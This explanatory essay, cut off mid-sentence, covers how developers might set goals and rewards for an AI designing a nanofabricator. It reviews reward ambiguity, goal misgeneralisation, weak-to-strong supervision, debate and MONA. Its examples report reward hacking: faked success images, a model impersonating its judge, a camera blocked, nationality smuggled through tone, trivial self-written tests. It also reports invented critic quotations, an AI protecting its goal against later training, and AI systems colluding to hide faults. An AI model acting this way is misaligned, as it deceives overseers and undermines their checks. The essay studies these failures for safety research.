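A goal learned on easy tasks often carries over to the hard one as long as the environment stays the same. For example, people's comparisons between complete attempts can't distinguish a reward from the same reward plus a potential-based bonus of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described. This ambiguity is harmless because the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. The comparisons also give no information about moves the system can't make in training, which is harmless only while those moves remain unavailable.

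A change of environment can make the ambiguity matter. Suppose that pressing a tool against a surface leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B half the time, and that each is worth 1. An expert's demonstrations reveal at most how good the action is on average. A learner could therefore conclude that A is worth 11 and B is worth −9, because these also average 1. Now suppose a new tool produces A nine times out of ten. The action is still worth 1, but the learned reward values it at

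0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 9 = 9.

If the learner had inferred −9 for A and 11 for B, the value would be −7. The original demonstrations fit both mistakes as well as the true values.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's chances of leading to each outcome are different in the new environment, a learned reward can give that action any average value and still fit the demonstrations perfectly. They point out that even a slight difference between a simulator and the real world can cause this problem. The theorem assumes that an action's reward may depend on its outcome. It also describes only which rewards fit the data, and a real learning program might well learn the simpler answer that A and B are both worth 1.

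Data from more than one environment can remove some of the ambiguity. If the expert also demonstrates the new tool, the two averages together show that both values are 1. Developers can also ask people to compare short fragments of attempts, including fragments that start in situations the system can't reach. For a nanofabricator, though, someone would have to demonstrate or judge parts of a task that nobody has done.

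### A mistake in one case out of a thousand

Developers usually test a learned reward by measuring its average error on examples they kept out of training, but a policy trained on that reward can be disastrous even when the average error is very small.

Suppose a learned reward scores images of placed atoms, giving 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It scores every ordinary image correctly. In 0.1 per cent of the training images, however, debris on the microscope tip makes an atom falsely appear perfectly placed, and the learned reward gives 1 when the true reward is 0. The average error is only 0.001, and a developer who tests the reward on 1,000 new images has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no image with the fault.

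The developer then trains a policy on this reward. In this example, the policy starts with a success rate of about 60 per cent, and careful work can raise it to at most 90 per cent.

| Policy | Attempts with a dirty tip | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careful work | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best under the learned reward | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

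Once the policy works as carefully as it can, the only way to raise its reward further is to dirty the tip. A policy that dirties the tip every time gets a perfect score but places no atoms. Its regret, the true reward it gives up compared with the best possible policy, is 0.9.

The mathematics shows what went wrong. Write D(y) for the share of situation y in the data, π(y) for its share under the new policy, and e(y) for the size of the learned reward's error there. Then

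Σ π(y) e(y) ≤ C × Σ D(y) e(y), where C = max π(y)/D(y).

C is the largest ratio of a situation's share under the new policy to its share in the data. The coverage coefficient of Foster and colleagues is also a maximum ratio. In the example, C is 1,000, so the policy's average error is at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. No error can exceed 1 anyway, so this bound guarantees nothing. If the policy made no situation more than ten times as common as in the data, its average error would be at most 0.01.

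Building a first nanofabricator would take more than such a modest change. In the design with forty choices, C is about 1.1 trillion if the data come from a policy that is right half the time at each choice. To keep the new policy's error below 0.01, the developer would need an average error on the data of less than about one in 100 trillion, which no practical test could confirm. The learned reward might still be right about the working design, but good test results would be only weak evidence of that.

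*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this problem. It starts from a base policy, such as the way people normally drive, and a stand-in reward that correlates with the true one under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimises the stand-in and ends up with less true reward than the base policy earned. In a traffic simulation, average speed predicted commuting time well as long as the cars drove as people do, but a policy trained to raise average speed did worse on the true reward than typical human driving. A learned reward that does well on the base policy's data meets the paper's standard for a good stand-in, but it can still be hacked. Likewise, optimising a surrogate model leads a design search to designs that the model scores wrongly.

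### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Even a reward that is always right during training may teach a system the wrong goal, because the system may learn a different goal that earns just as much reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that kept their skills in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. In a video game called CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It was still good at getting past the obstacles.

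Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to learning systems of any kind. Under their definition, the system must still have the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal, so a system that breaks down doesn't count. The table gives further examples. Langosco and colleagues ran the experiments with cheese, coloured shapes and keys, and Shah and colleagues ran the rest.

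| Task | Training | Test | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Reach a yellow line | Only yellow lines | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually chose the gem (89%) |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests |
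| Collect apples and avoid monsters | 25 moves, with monsters almost always present | 200 moves, with the monsters often gone after 25 | Kept collecting shields it no longer needed |
| Visit spheres in the right order | A partner shows the right order | A partner shows a wrong order | Followed the partner and lost reward |
| Work out sums, asking for unknown values | Ten examples with two unknowns each | 6 + 2, with no unknowns | Asked for the value of 6 |

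The last case involved Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. It had learned the task from the ten examples in its prompt, without any reward, so the problem can also occur outside reinforcement learning.

In the yellow line example, nothing in training determined whether the target was a line or something yellow. The keys show a different danger. They were useful for opening chests, but the agent kept gathering them when it had more than it could use. A curriculum for a nanofabricator would reward many useful intermediate products, so a system could similarly learn to make components for their own sake.

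An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost little reward. When they gave it a misleading partner, it navigated skilfully from one wrong sphere to the next and kept losing reward, even though it could observe the losses.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a system with two separate parts. One part predicts the results of actions, and the other, a learned reward, ranks those results. Better predictions reduce blunders, but if the learned reward is biased, they also help the system plan more effectively for the wrong goal, which can increase the harm.

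More varied training often helps. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. The monster-avoiding agent behaved almost perfectly if its training games lasted 100 moves, because it then spent some time without monsters. The maze agent needed more variation. It still relied on location when the cheese could appear anywhere within a small area in the corner, and stopped only when that area became quite large.

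A developer can use this remedy for differences that somebody has thought of. To separate true atom positions from convincing images, the training could include some parts that people check by another method. But a developer can't vary a feature that nobody has noticed, or one that is the same in every small task. For example, no single-atom task includes a finished machine that could ignore an order to stop.

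*CoinRun* (2023) reports a possible way around this problem. Its agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then kept learning, without rewards, on levels with the coin elsewhere. It learned to go for the coin. So a system may be able to correct its goal from unlabelled experience, provided that experience separates two things it had confused. For a nanofabricator, some of that experience would come only when the system was already doing the real work.

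### From safe tasks to dangerous ones

Yudkowsky's 2022 argument about training on safe tasks also concerns the system's goal. A system able to build nanotechnology might also be able to kill the people operating it. Its developers can't let it make fatal mistakes and then penalise it, so they have to teach it the goal on tasks where mistakes are safe. The system must keep that goal in situations unlike those in training. For instance, a weak system never has a realistic chance to overpower its operators, so nobody can observe what it would do if it had one.

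He expects a system's skill to survive this change better than its goal. If the system has a false belief about chemistry, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief, but if it has a wrong goal that earns full reward on every safe task, training doesn't correct the goal. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but once people had advanced technology, they used some of it for contraception.

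The experiments with coins and keys support part of this argument, because the agents kept their skills while pursuing the wrong goal. The theorems about ambiguous rewards support the claim that success on safe tasks doesn't determine the goal. But neither shows that a goal learned on safe tasks will usually be dangerous. That depends on which of the many possible goals training tends to produce, and Yudkowsky relies heavily on evolution as evidence about that.

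In 2023, alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejected the comparison between human evolution and AI training. Evolution shapes what people value only indirectly, through genes that set up the brain's way of learning and its built-in rewards. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them value it. Training an AI directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, and Pope expects that network to have some concept of human values during training. He therefore thinks human evolution is a poor guide to how one trained system will behave in a new setting.

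Pope applied the same reasoning to ice cream, which Yudkowsky uses as an example of a preference that evolution never intended. People like ice cream because eating it activates their built-in rewards, so in Pope's view the learning process worked as usual. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, though he admits this is not easy with learned rewards that nobody fully understands. A commenter replied that the ancestral environment contained no ice cream, so nothing in it could distinguish a taste for nutritious food from a taste for ice cream. This reply is strong when the hard task is new, because a developer can't withhold reward from an action that never occurs in training.

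Pope also discussed a task much like building a nanofabricator. Yudkowsky had asked how anyone could get an AI to duplicate a strawberry down to its cells without causing a catastrophe. Pope answered that developers shouldn't try to give a system that single goal, because training instils a behaviour roughly in proportion to the examples available, and there are essentially no examples of people duplicating strawberries. There are many examples of people following instructions, doing research and avoiding needless disruption. He would train a system on those broader objectives, then direct it towards the strawberry through many steps of largely automated research, with people supervising.

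This reply holds that the system can learn a broad goal that applies to both easy and hard tasks, so developers don't have to teach the hard task's own goal on easier ones. A request for the nanofabricator is then just another instruction. This is probably the most useful reply for someone who has no example of the machine, but the broad goal can be ambiguous too. "Do what people ask" and "produce results that people approve of" mostly lead to the same behavior when people can easily judge the results. They may lead to different behavior when a system presents an unfamiliar machine to people who can't tell whether it is safe.

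Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, sees reward as a tool for shaping how a system thinks, and rejects the premise that it must correctly describe the goal in every situation. To teach a dog to stand on its hind legs, for example, a trainer may give it a treat for lifting its front paws. On this view, developers need rewards that produce good habits of thought in training, even if those rewards would not be safe for a superhuman system to maximise.

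Turner also doubts that goals are especially likely to fail as an AI's skills grow. Suppose developers want an AI to care about bananas, and by the middle of training it does. It then has a reason to steer its later training to keep that goal, since losing it would lead to fewer bananas. If the AI turns out to care about fruit in general, Turner would say that training gave it the wrong goal from the start. He offers this as a plausible case, not proof of safety.

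The banana argument makes the early stages of training more important, because a system that cares about fruit has the same reason to protect its goal as one that cares about bananas. Turner thinks the main difficulty is that training may instil values nobody wanted. Yet a developer who rewards the system only with bananas can't tell from its behaviour which goal it has. The three writers therefore disagree mostly about how likely training is to produce the intended goal. Pope and Turner are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Nobody has run an experiment on a system as capable as the ones they have in mind.

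### How far skill carries over

All this assumes that a system trained on easy tasks will be good at hard ones. Studies of language models give conflicting evidence. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy problems often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard problems. Ding and colleagues (2024) got the best results when training and test problems were equally difficult. Pikus and colleagues (2025), using GRPO, found that training on the hardest problems worked best.

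Part of the confusion may come from relying on people's opinions of what is difficult. Kordi and colleagues instead used the past results of thousands of language models on six sets of test questions, covering subjects such as mathematics and science. They gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen to fit the formula

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)).

A model has a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and about a 12 per cent chance if the question is two units harder. The researchers divided each set of questions into ten levels of difficulty. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

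Kordi and colleagues found that training helped most on questions at neighbouring difficulty levels, and helped less as the gap grew. When the gap was large, a trained model sometimes did worse than it had without training. This favours raising the difficulty in small steps over jumping from easy tasks to the hard one. It is less clear whether this holds for larger models, or for reinforcement learning, since these models learned by imitating correct answers.

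The study also found that people are poor judges of which questions will be difficult for a model. Longer answers tended to go with harder questions in one set of mathematics problems (a correlation of 0.56), but with easier ones in a broad set of questions on academic subjects (−0.28). A developer who orders molecular tasks from easy to hard by intuition could therefore get the order wrong, and would do better to measure the model's success rate on each task.

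Reinforcement learning did better in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026). The study trained models on problems based on graphs with at most 14 nodes and connections in total, then tested them on larger ones. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, carried over best. The other training methods, except plain imitation of worked solutions, also improved results on the larger graphs. The models had more trouble when the same procedure appeared in a different representation than when the problem got bigger. Going from single bonds to a complete nanofabricator would probably involve both kinds of change.

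Each of these studies measures skill by checking answers against what the researchers had already decided was correct. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability or was pursuing a different goal. If skill carries over only to slightly harder tasks, a system trained on small tasks is more likely to be useless than dangerous when someone asks it for a nanofabricator. Developers would have to train it on many intermediate tasks, which would also give them more chances to notice a wrong goal.

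A model trained to judge solutions may carry its skill over to harder tasks better than one trained to produce them. According to Kordi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems didn't necessarily solve harder ones, but reward models could generalise to them. Developers could then train a reward model on small tasks and use it to reward attempts at larger ones, though they would be relying on it in the cases where they couldn't check its judgments.

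### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People who supervise a system that is better at chemistry than they are will sometimes reward the wrong thing. The system could learn to repeat their mistakes, or it could infer what they meant to reward. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weak language model in place of the human supervisor.

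They first trained a small model on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, with some errors, and a much stronger model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the strong model trained on correct answers 80, the student has recovered half the gap between 60 and 80. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

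Comparing a strong model trained on weak labels with the same model trained on correct answers comes closer to measuring whether a goal transfers than the tests with easy and hard problems do. The model trained on correct answers shows that the strong model can do the task. If the model trained on weak labels does worse, those labels probably failed to convey what the task was, although the correct answers may also have taught the other model something new.

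On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80 per cent by changing the training to encourage confident predictions, which makes it easier for GPT-4 to disagree with a mistaken label. On chess puzzles, the best method was to use models of intermediate strength, each supervising the next.

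The students did much worse at reward modelling, where they predicted which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. This is the task most like learning an objective from human judgements. None of the methods worked consistently on every type of task, and the researchers presented them as early evidence that progress was possible.

Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why real supervision may be harder than in their experiment. First, an advanced system will probably have learned a great deal about how people think, so it may easily predict and reproduce human mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable knowledge of a small model's errors. Second, GPT-4's training text already contained human-level work on tasks like those in the experiment. Weak labels may have been enough to bring out this knowledge, but a system has no text describing a working nanofabricator to learn from.

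Later theoretical work looks at what limits the method. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the main limits come from the supervisor and from what the training asks the student to match. Under certain assumptions, the student's error satisfies

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them,

with all three measured in the same way. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, for example, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has no disagreement and gains nothing. The paper accordingly warns against training for too long on weak labels, since the student eventually learns the supervisor's mistakes as well.

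Choosing when to stop training is easier if developers can check the results against some correct answers. Burns and colleagues did this repeatedly while developing their methods. A nanofabricator project would have correct answers only for its easier tasks, where the best stopping point might be different. The theory also requires a supervisor whose judgements stay accurate on new cases and whose confidence matches its accuracy. Developers therefore can't rely on the stronger system alone, and have good reason to help the people who judge its work make fewer mistakes.

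## Having people judge designs they could not produce

People can often recognise good work that they could not do themselves. If this is true of machine designs, a developer can get reward data for designing a nanofabricator by asking people who could not design one to score an AI system's proposals. A person working alone would soon face designs too difficult to judge, so researchers have proposed several ways for AI systems to help.

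### When judging is easier than producing

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Their example is finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. With 40 towns there are about 10^46 possible trips, and if roads join only some pairs of towns, every known method can take an extremely long time to find one that works. But anyone can check a proposed trip by confirming that it includes every town and that its 40 roads exist.

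Judging an answer is no easier than producing it when the answer is only yes or no. Someone told only that a round trip exists must solve the problem to check the answer. Leike and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation too. For a yes, the trip itself is enough. A no is harder to explain, because no known form of explanation is short for every map.

The claim that a nanofabricator will work is hard to judge, because it means that no combination of heat, wear, stray molecules and misplaced atoms will stop the machine, and nobody can check every combination. A single alleged fault is much easier to judge, because a critic can point to one bearing and show that it jams. This is why most proposals for assisted judgement use AI systems to look for faults.

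A design can also be too large for a person to judge. In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that builds nanomachinery by sending megabytes of instructions to tiny manipulators, which place trillions of atoms. He argued that no human could check what all those instructions were for.

### Helpers that train the next helper

In reward modelling, people judge an agent's attempts, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the agent on those predictions. People have to keep judging new attempts while the agent learns. In Atari experiments that Leike and colleagues describe, when an agent was trained on a frozen reward model, its predicted reward kept rising while its real game score fell sharply.

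Their proposal for harder tasks is recursive reward modelling, which repeats this procedure with help from earlier agents. For a nanofabricator, it might go like this:

1. People judge small tasks unaided and train a first agent to do them, such as finding errors in energy calculations.
2. A second agent designs bearings. The first agent checks the calculations behind each design, and people use its reports to score the bearings.
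3. A third agent designs arms that contain bearings, and the second agent helps people to score those.

Each helper's task has to be simpler than the task it helps people to judge. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. The helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so a person can score the book without reading all of it. As the chain of helpers grows, people do a smaller share of the judging themselves.

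People score whole designs using reports on friction, heat, strength and so on, and these scores are the reward data. Nobody needs to have seen a working machine, but somebody has to list everything the reports should cover. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent may do anything with an aspect the list omits. For instance, if no report covers waste, training may favour a machine that releases poisonous waste. They suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions. This would still miss any omissions the second agent doesn't recognise, including some that a working example would have revealed.

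Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would accumulate along the chain of helpers. If each of ten generations preserved 95 per cent of the good judgements before it and corrected none of the bad ones, only about 60 per cent of the good judgements would survive. Helpers that looked for one another's mistakes might instead reduce the errors. Chess puzzle experiments by Burns and colleagues give slight evidence for this hopeful case, since a chain of increasingly strong supervisors worked best, but the puzzles had known answers.

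### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and the winner earns the reward. The systems may know far more than the judge, but each has a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case. If they disagree about a design, one system might defend a bearing while the other tries to show that it jams, and the judge has to settle only that point. The verdicts on such disputes become reward data for a task that has no examples.

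Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on non-experts in the subject. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Before reading the debate, people chose the statement they believed, and they chose again afterward.

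Hearing arguments for both statements raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but they were still wrong in more than 40 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When a single adviser argued for one of the two statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

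Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. The researchers count this as evidence that the benefit carries over, but their statistical test does not rule out chance. A nanofabricator project would need many separate debates if what judges learn from one doesn't help them judge the next part of the design.

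*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent. With debate, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges. Carro and colleagues had less success with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall may be due to chance.

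Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their version, one system proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and tried five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In three pairings, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

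The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but a developer could measure both conditions on small molecular tasks with known answers before relying on a critic for larger ones. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect.

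In the three successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by lowering the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. As with automatic checkers, these mistakes do the most damage when good designs are rare.

### Debate during training

Judging is harder during training, because the system can keep trying until it finds out what the judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One model played both an author, who wrote solutions, and a critic, who attacked them. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

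Without a critic, the author's reward rose while its accuracy fell. The author learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them 30 per cent of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and then held up much better. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but holding up better afterwards is valuable to a developer who has no correct answers and so can't tell when to stop training.

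The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but may leave too little room to explain a subtle fault. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the author's solution. Letting the author reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Further argument may therefore be more useful in training than Elasky and colleagues found it for judging finished answers.

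Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to tell good solutions from bad ones, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge. A critic of nanofabricator designs might likewise find a real fault but fail to convince the judge of it.

### Approving each step without waiting for the result

People can also judge a project one step at a time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this that limits what the system can learn from later rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action at time t includes everything that follows:

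rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Under MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), training considers only

rₜ + qₜ,

where rₜ is the immediate reward and qₜ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps the rest of the project. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In one test of MONA, a simulated agent has to push a box into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the exercise when it detects a box entering. There are two boxes, so the agent can block the camera with one of them and then push both into the hole. Ordinary training teaches it to do this, because the reward for the second box makes the earlier move worthwhile. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole would see no benefit in the move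 and so have no reason to approve it, even if they didn't recognise the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same difference with language models. They had one model write tests for a program and then write the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed those tests but failed better ones. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the researchers' tests.

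Another model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used the summaries to decide on the loans. Ordinary training taught it to convey nationality through tone, so it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this, but the hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model would make from each summary. Approval therefore has to rest on the overseer's own forecast.

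With this method, an overseer would score every proposed component or experiment for a nanofabricator long before one exists. The overseer could spend months on a score, or commission a research project to determine it. Scores for single steps can make a hopeless search manageable, but the theorem on process rewards assumes the scores are never wrong. Overseers would often be wrong about a machine nobody has built. In the digital evolution experiment, for example, an overseer would probably have rejected the harmful mutations that led to the hardest function.

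Farquhar and colleagues accept a drawback of this kind. They doubt that MONA could have taught the Go program AlphaGo its "Move 37", because expert players understood the move only later. MONA also doesn't address deception within a single step, such as one persuasive report on a faulty bearing. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, but they think developers may need it when AI strategies become too hard for people to follow.

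### Ten thousand checks

Even very good judges will miss faults in a large design. Suppose a machine has 10,000 parts and each part needs a separate check. The designer gets a tenth of the parts wrong, and the judge finds 99 per cent of the faults. Each part has a 0.1 per cent chance of still being faulty after the review. On average ten faults remain, and the chance that no faults remain is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005 per cent.

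| Reviewers | Average number of faults left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 0.005% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 0.1 | 90% |
| Two, when a tenth of the faults missed by the first are invisible to both | 1.1 | 34% |

A second reviewer helps a lot if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Two copies of the same AI model probably make related mistakes, as do two people who rely on the same simulation.

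Faults in how parts interact add to the number that people miss. Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as one in which at least two steps are necessary together but insufficient alone. Many engineering faults are like this, such as a bearing that jams only when it is next to a certain part. If each of the 10,000 parts touches six others, there are also 30,000 pairs to check, and at the same miss rate the average number of remaining faults rises from 10 to 40. Parts that don't touch can also affect each other through heat or vibration, and the machine has about 50 million possible pairs.

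Redundancy reduces the harm from the faults that remain. If each of 10,000 jobs can be done in two independent ways, and each way has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault, there is about a 99 per cent chance that every job has at least one way that works. However, the extra parts create more interactions.

Testing in stages makes faults easier to find. An engineer who builds the whole machine first will almost certainly see it fail, and any of the 10,000 parts could be responsible. If the engineer instead tests groups of 100 parts, about 90 of the 100 groups will be sound, and each failure narrows the search to 100 parts. Joining the sound groups and testing again reveals faulty interactions while the assembly is still fairly small. If these tests caught 95 per cent of the ten faults left by the review, the chance that none remained would rise from 0.005 per cent to about 61 per cent. Developers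 therefore have good reason to reward designs that people can test in pieces, even if a more compact design looks better on paper.

### Judging a plan that nobody can safely try

Staged tests work only if people can survive a failure. In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, discussed failures that people could not survive. Alfour asked how AI supervisors could learn to judge dangerous plans when all their practice had been on harmless ones.

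Christiano's basic scheme has two parts. A planning AI proposes actions, and people reward it according to the consequences they expect. A supervising AI answers their questions about those consequences, for instance whether a machine will change the temperature of a room, and people reward it for accurate answers. Training should then favour a planner that tries to produce good actions, as long as any action it knows people would dislike gets a low reward. According to Christiano, the two main ways this could fail are that the evaluations might not be good enough, or that the planner might behave well in training but pursue another goal later.

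Alfour expected the scheme to break down once the planner could plan years ahead. By then, the supervisor would have learned to judge plans that cover a day, and the planner would have learned to avoid bad plans of that length. The planner would then propose a harmful long-term plan, which the supervisor and the people would approve.

Christiano replied that Alfour had left out the crucial step, which is how the planner learned to make catastrophic plans while the supervisor did not learn to recognise them. Neither AI has any practical experience of such plans. In Christiano's scheme, both are parts of one network and see the same data, including the result if the planner consults a calculator. Whatever lets the planner reason about longer periods should therefore be available to the supervisor too.

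Alfour answered that a planner acting in the world would gradually become part of a larger system of tools, stored notes and other programs. More of the reasoning would happen outside the network, where the supervisor would see less of it. Christiano agreed that a network with even a simple workspace can reason in new ways, and that common safety methods do little about this risk. But he thought that moving the problem to a later, larger system didn't explain why it was hard. The planner would have to keep that system under control, and people could judge its plans for doing so.

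Christiano's challenge is a good one, because if the supervisor has never seen such a plan, neither has the planner. But the two parts can share knowledge without the supervisor reporting it. People can check the supervisor's answers against the results of a harmless plan, but not of a catastrophic one. In training, a supervisor that gives answers people will believe could earn the same rewards as one that reports what it knows. Christiano said his own work concentrated on this case, in which the planner understands something the supervisor's answers leave out.

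### Many competing systems or one narrow one

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) treats advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent with a goal of its own. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which he adapted from that report, argues that people can readily prevent collusion among AI systems that answer questions, and can therefore apply even untrusted superintelligent systems to hard problems. In a nanofabricator project, some systems could design components, others look for faults in them, and others compare rival designs.

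The argument for Drexler's approach is that large conspiracies are hard to keep together. Suppose 20 systems review a design and each has a 90 per cent chance of joining a cover-up. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them join is about 12 per cent. If they are copies that always decide alike, it is 90 per cent. The approach therefore depends on making the systems different and limiting what they can communicate.

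Yudkowsky objected that people should not expect to stop 20 systems much smarter than themselves from cooperating when all 20 would benefit, since the systems might find a way to cooperate that no person had thought of. A defender of the approach replied that rejecting so many promising methods requires something like a theorem, not just general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would include a defector, but doubted that this would help people.

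Another participant took a position between them. This participant agreed that a large and carefully designed group of systems could make collusion very unlikely, but expected two very capable systems in an unrestricted debate to collude. They preferred to use AI inside search programs whose answers don't depend on trusting it. One such program divides the possible designs into sets and discards a set when a calculation proves that it can't contain the best design. An AI can suggest which set to examine first, and a bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the final answer wrong.

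Yudkowsky preferred a single AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and one use for it. Its developers would try to make it accept correction, and an alarm would sound if it thought about AI design, its programmers or any other minds. He considered this safer than having AI systems watch each other for deception, because those systems would have to think about minds and deception all the time. He still expected the narrow system to fail, and called it only a less hopeless choice.

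He also insisted that developers should end that whole line of research after an alarm. If they only stopped the offending train of thought and carried on, they would eventually miss one. Even an alarm that caught 95 per cent of such thoughts would have about a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one of 20.

Critics in the same discussion doubted such a system could do the job. One suspected that any use of nanotechnology powerful enough for Yudkowsky's purpose might require the system to think about minds. Another thought he was overlooking the many intermediate steps and extensive lab work, probably by robots, that nanotechnology would need.

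Yudkowsky's restriction also rules out much of the help that human judges would want. A debater has to consider what will persuade its audience, and the author in Kenton and colleagues' experiment ended up impersonating the judge. A system that knew nothing about people would be unlikely to learn this trick, but it would also be bad at explaining its design to them, so its developers would have to base the reward more on simulations and laboratory tests.

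The two proposals can partly be combined. Separate systems could design bearings, arms and power supplies without reasoning about minds, and people could compare the designs. This would suit parts that engineers can test separately. Somebody would still have to judge how the parts work together, and no system in the project would design the whole machine.

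## Stating the goal in words

A developer who wants a nanofabricator could ask a language model to design one. The model's training data include no examples of such a machine, but they contain a great deal about machines, atoms and chemical bonds, so the model can interpret the request fairly well. Training on thousands of other tasks has also taught it to do what people ask. If this is enough, developers can set the goal without an example, and the missing reward data are a much smaller problem.

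A request can specify a new task. For example, someone might ask for a program that sorts a list from largest to smallest but leaves every negative number where it is. Few people have probably ever wanted such a program, but a good language model can write it without having seen one, because it has learned what each part of the request means.

### How models learn to follow instructions

A model fresh from pretraining only predicts how a text continues. After "Design a bearing that runs without oil", it may well produce four more exam questions. Developers therefore collect instructions of many kinds, write or choose a good response to each, and train the model to raise

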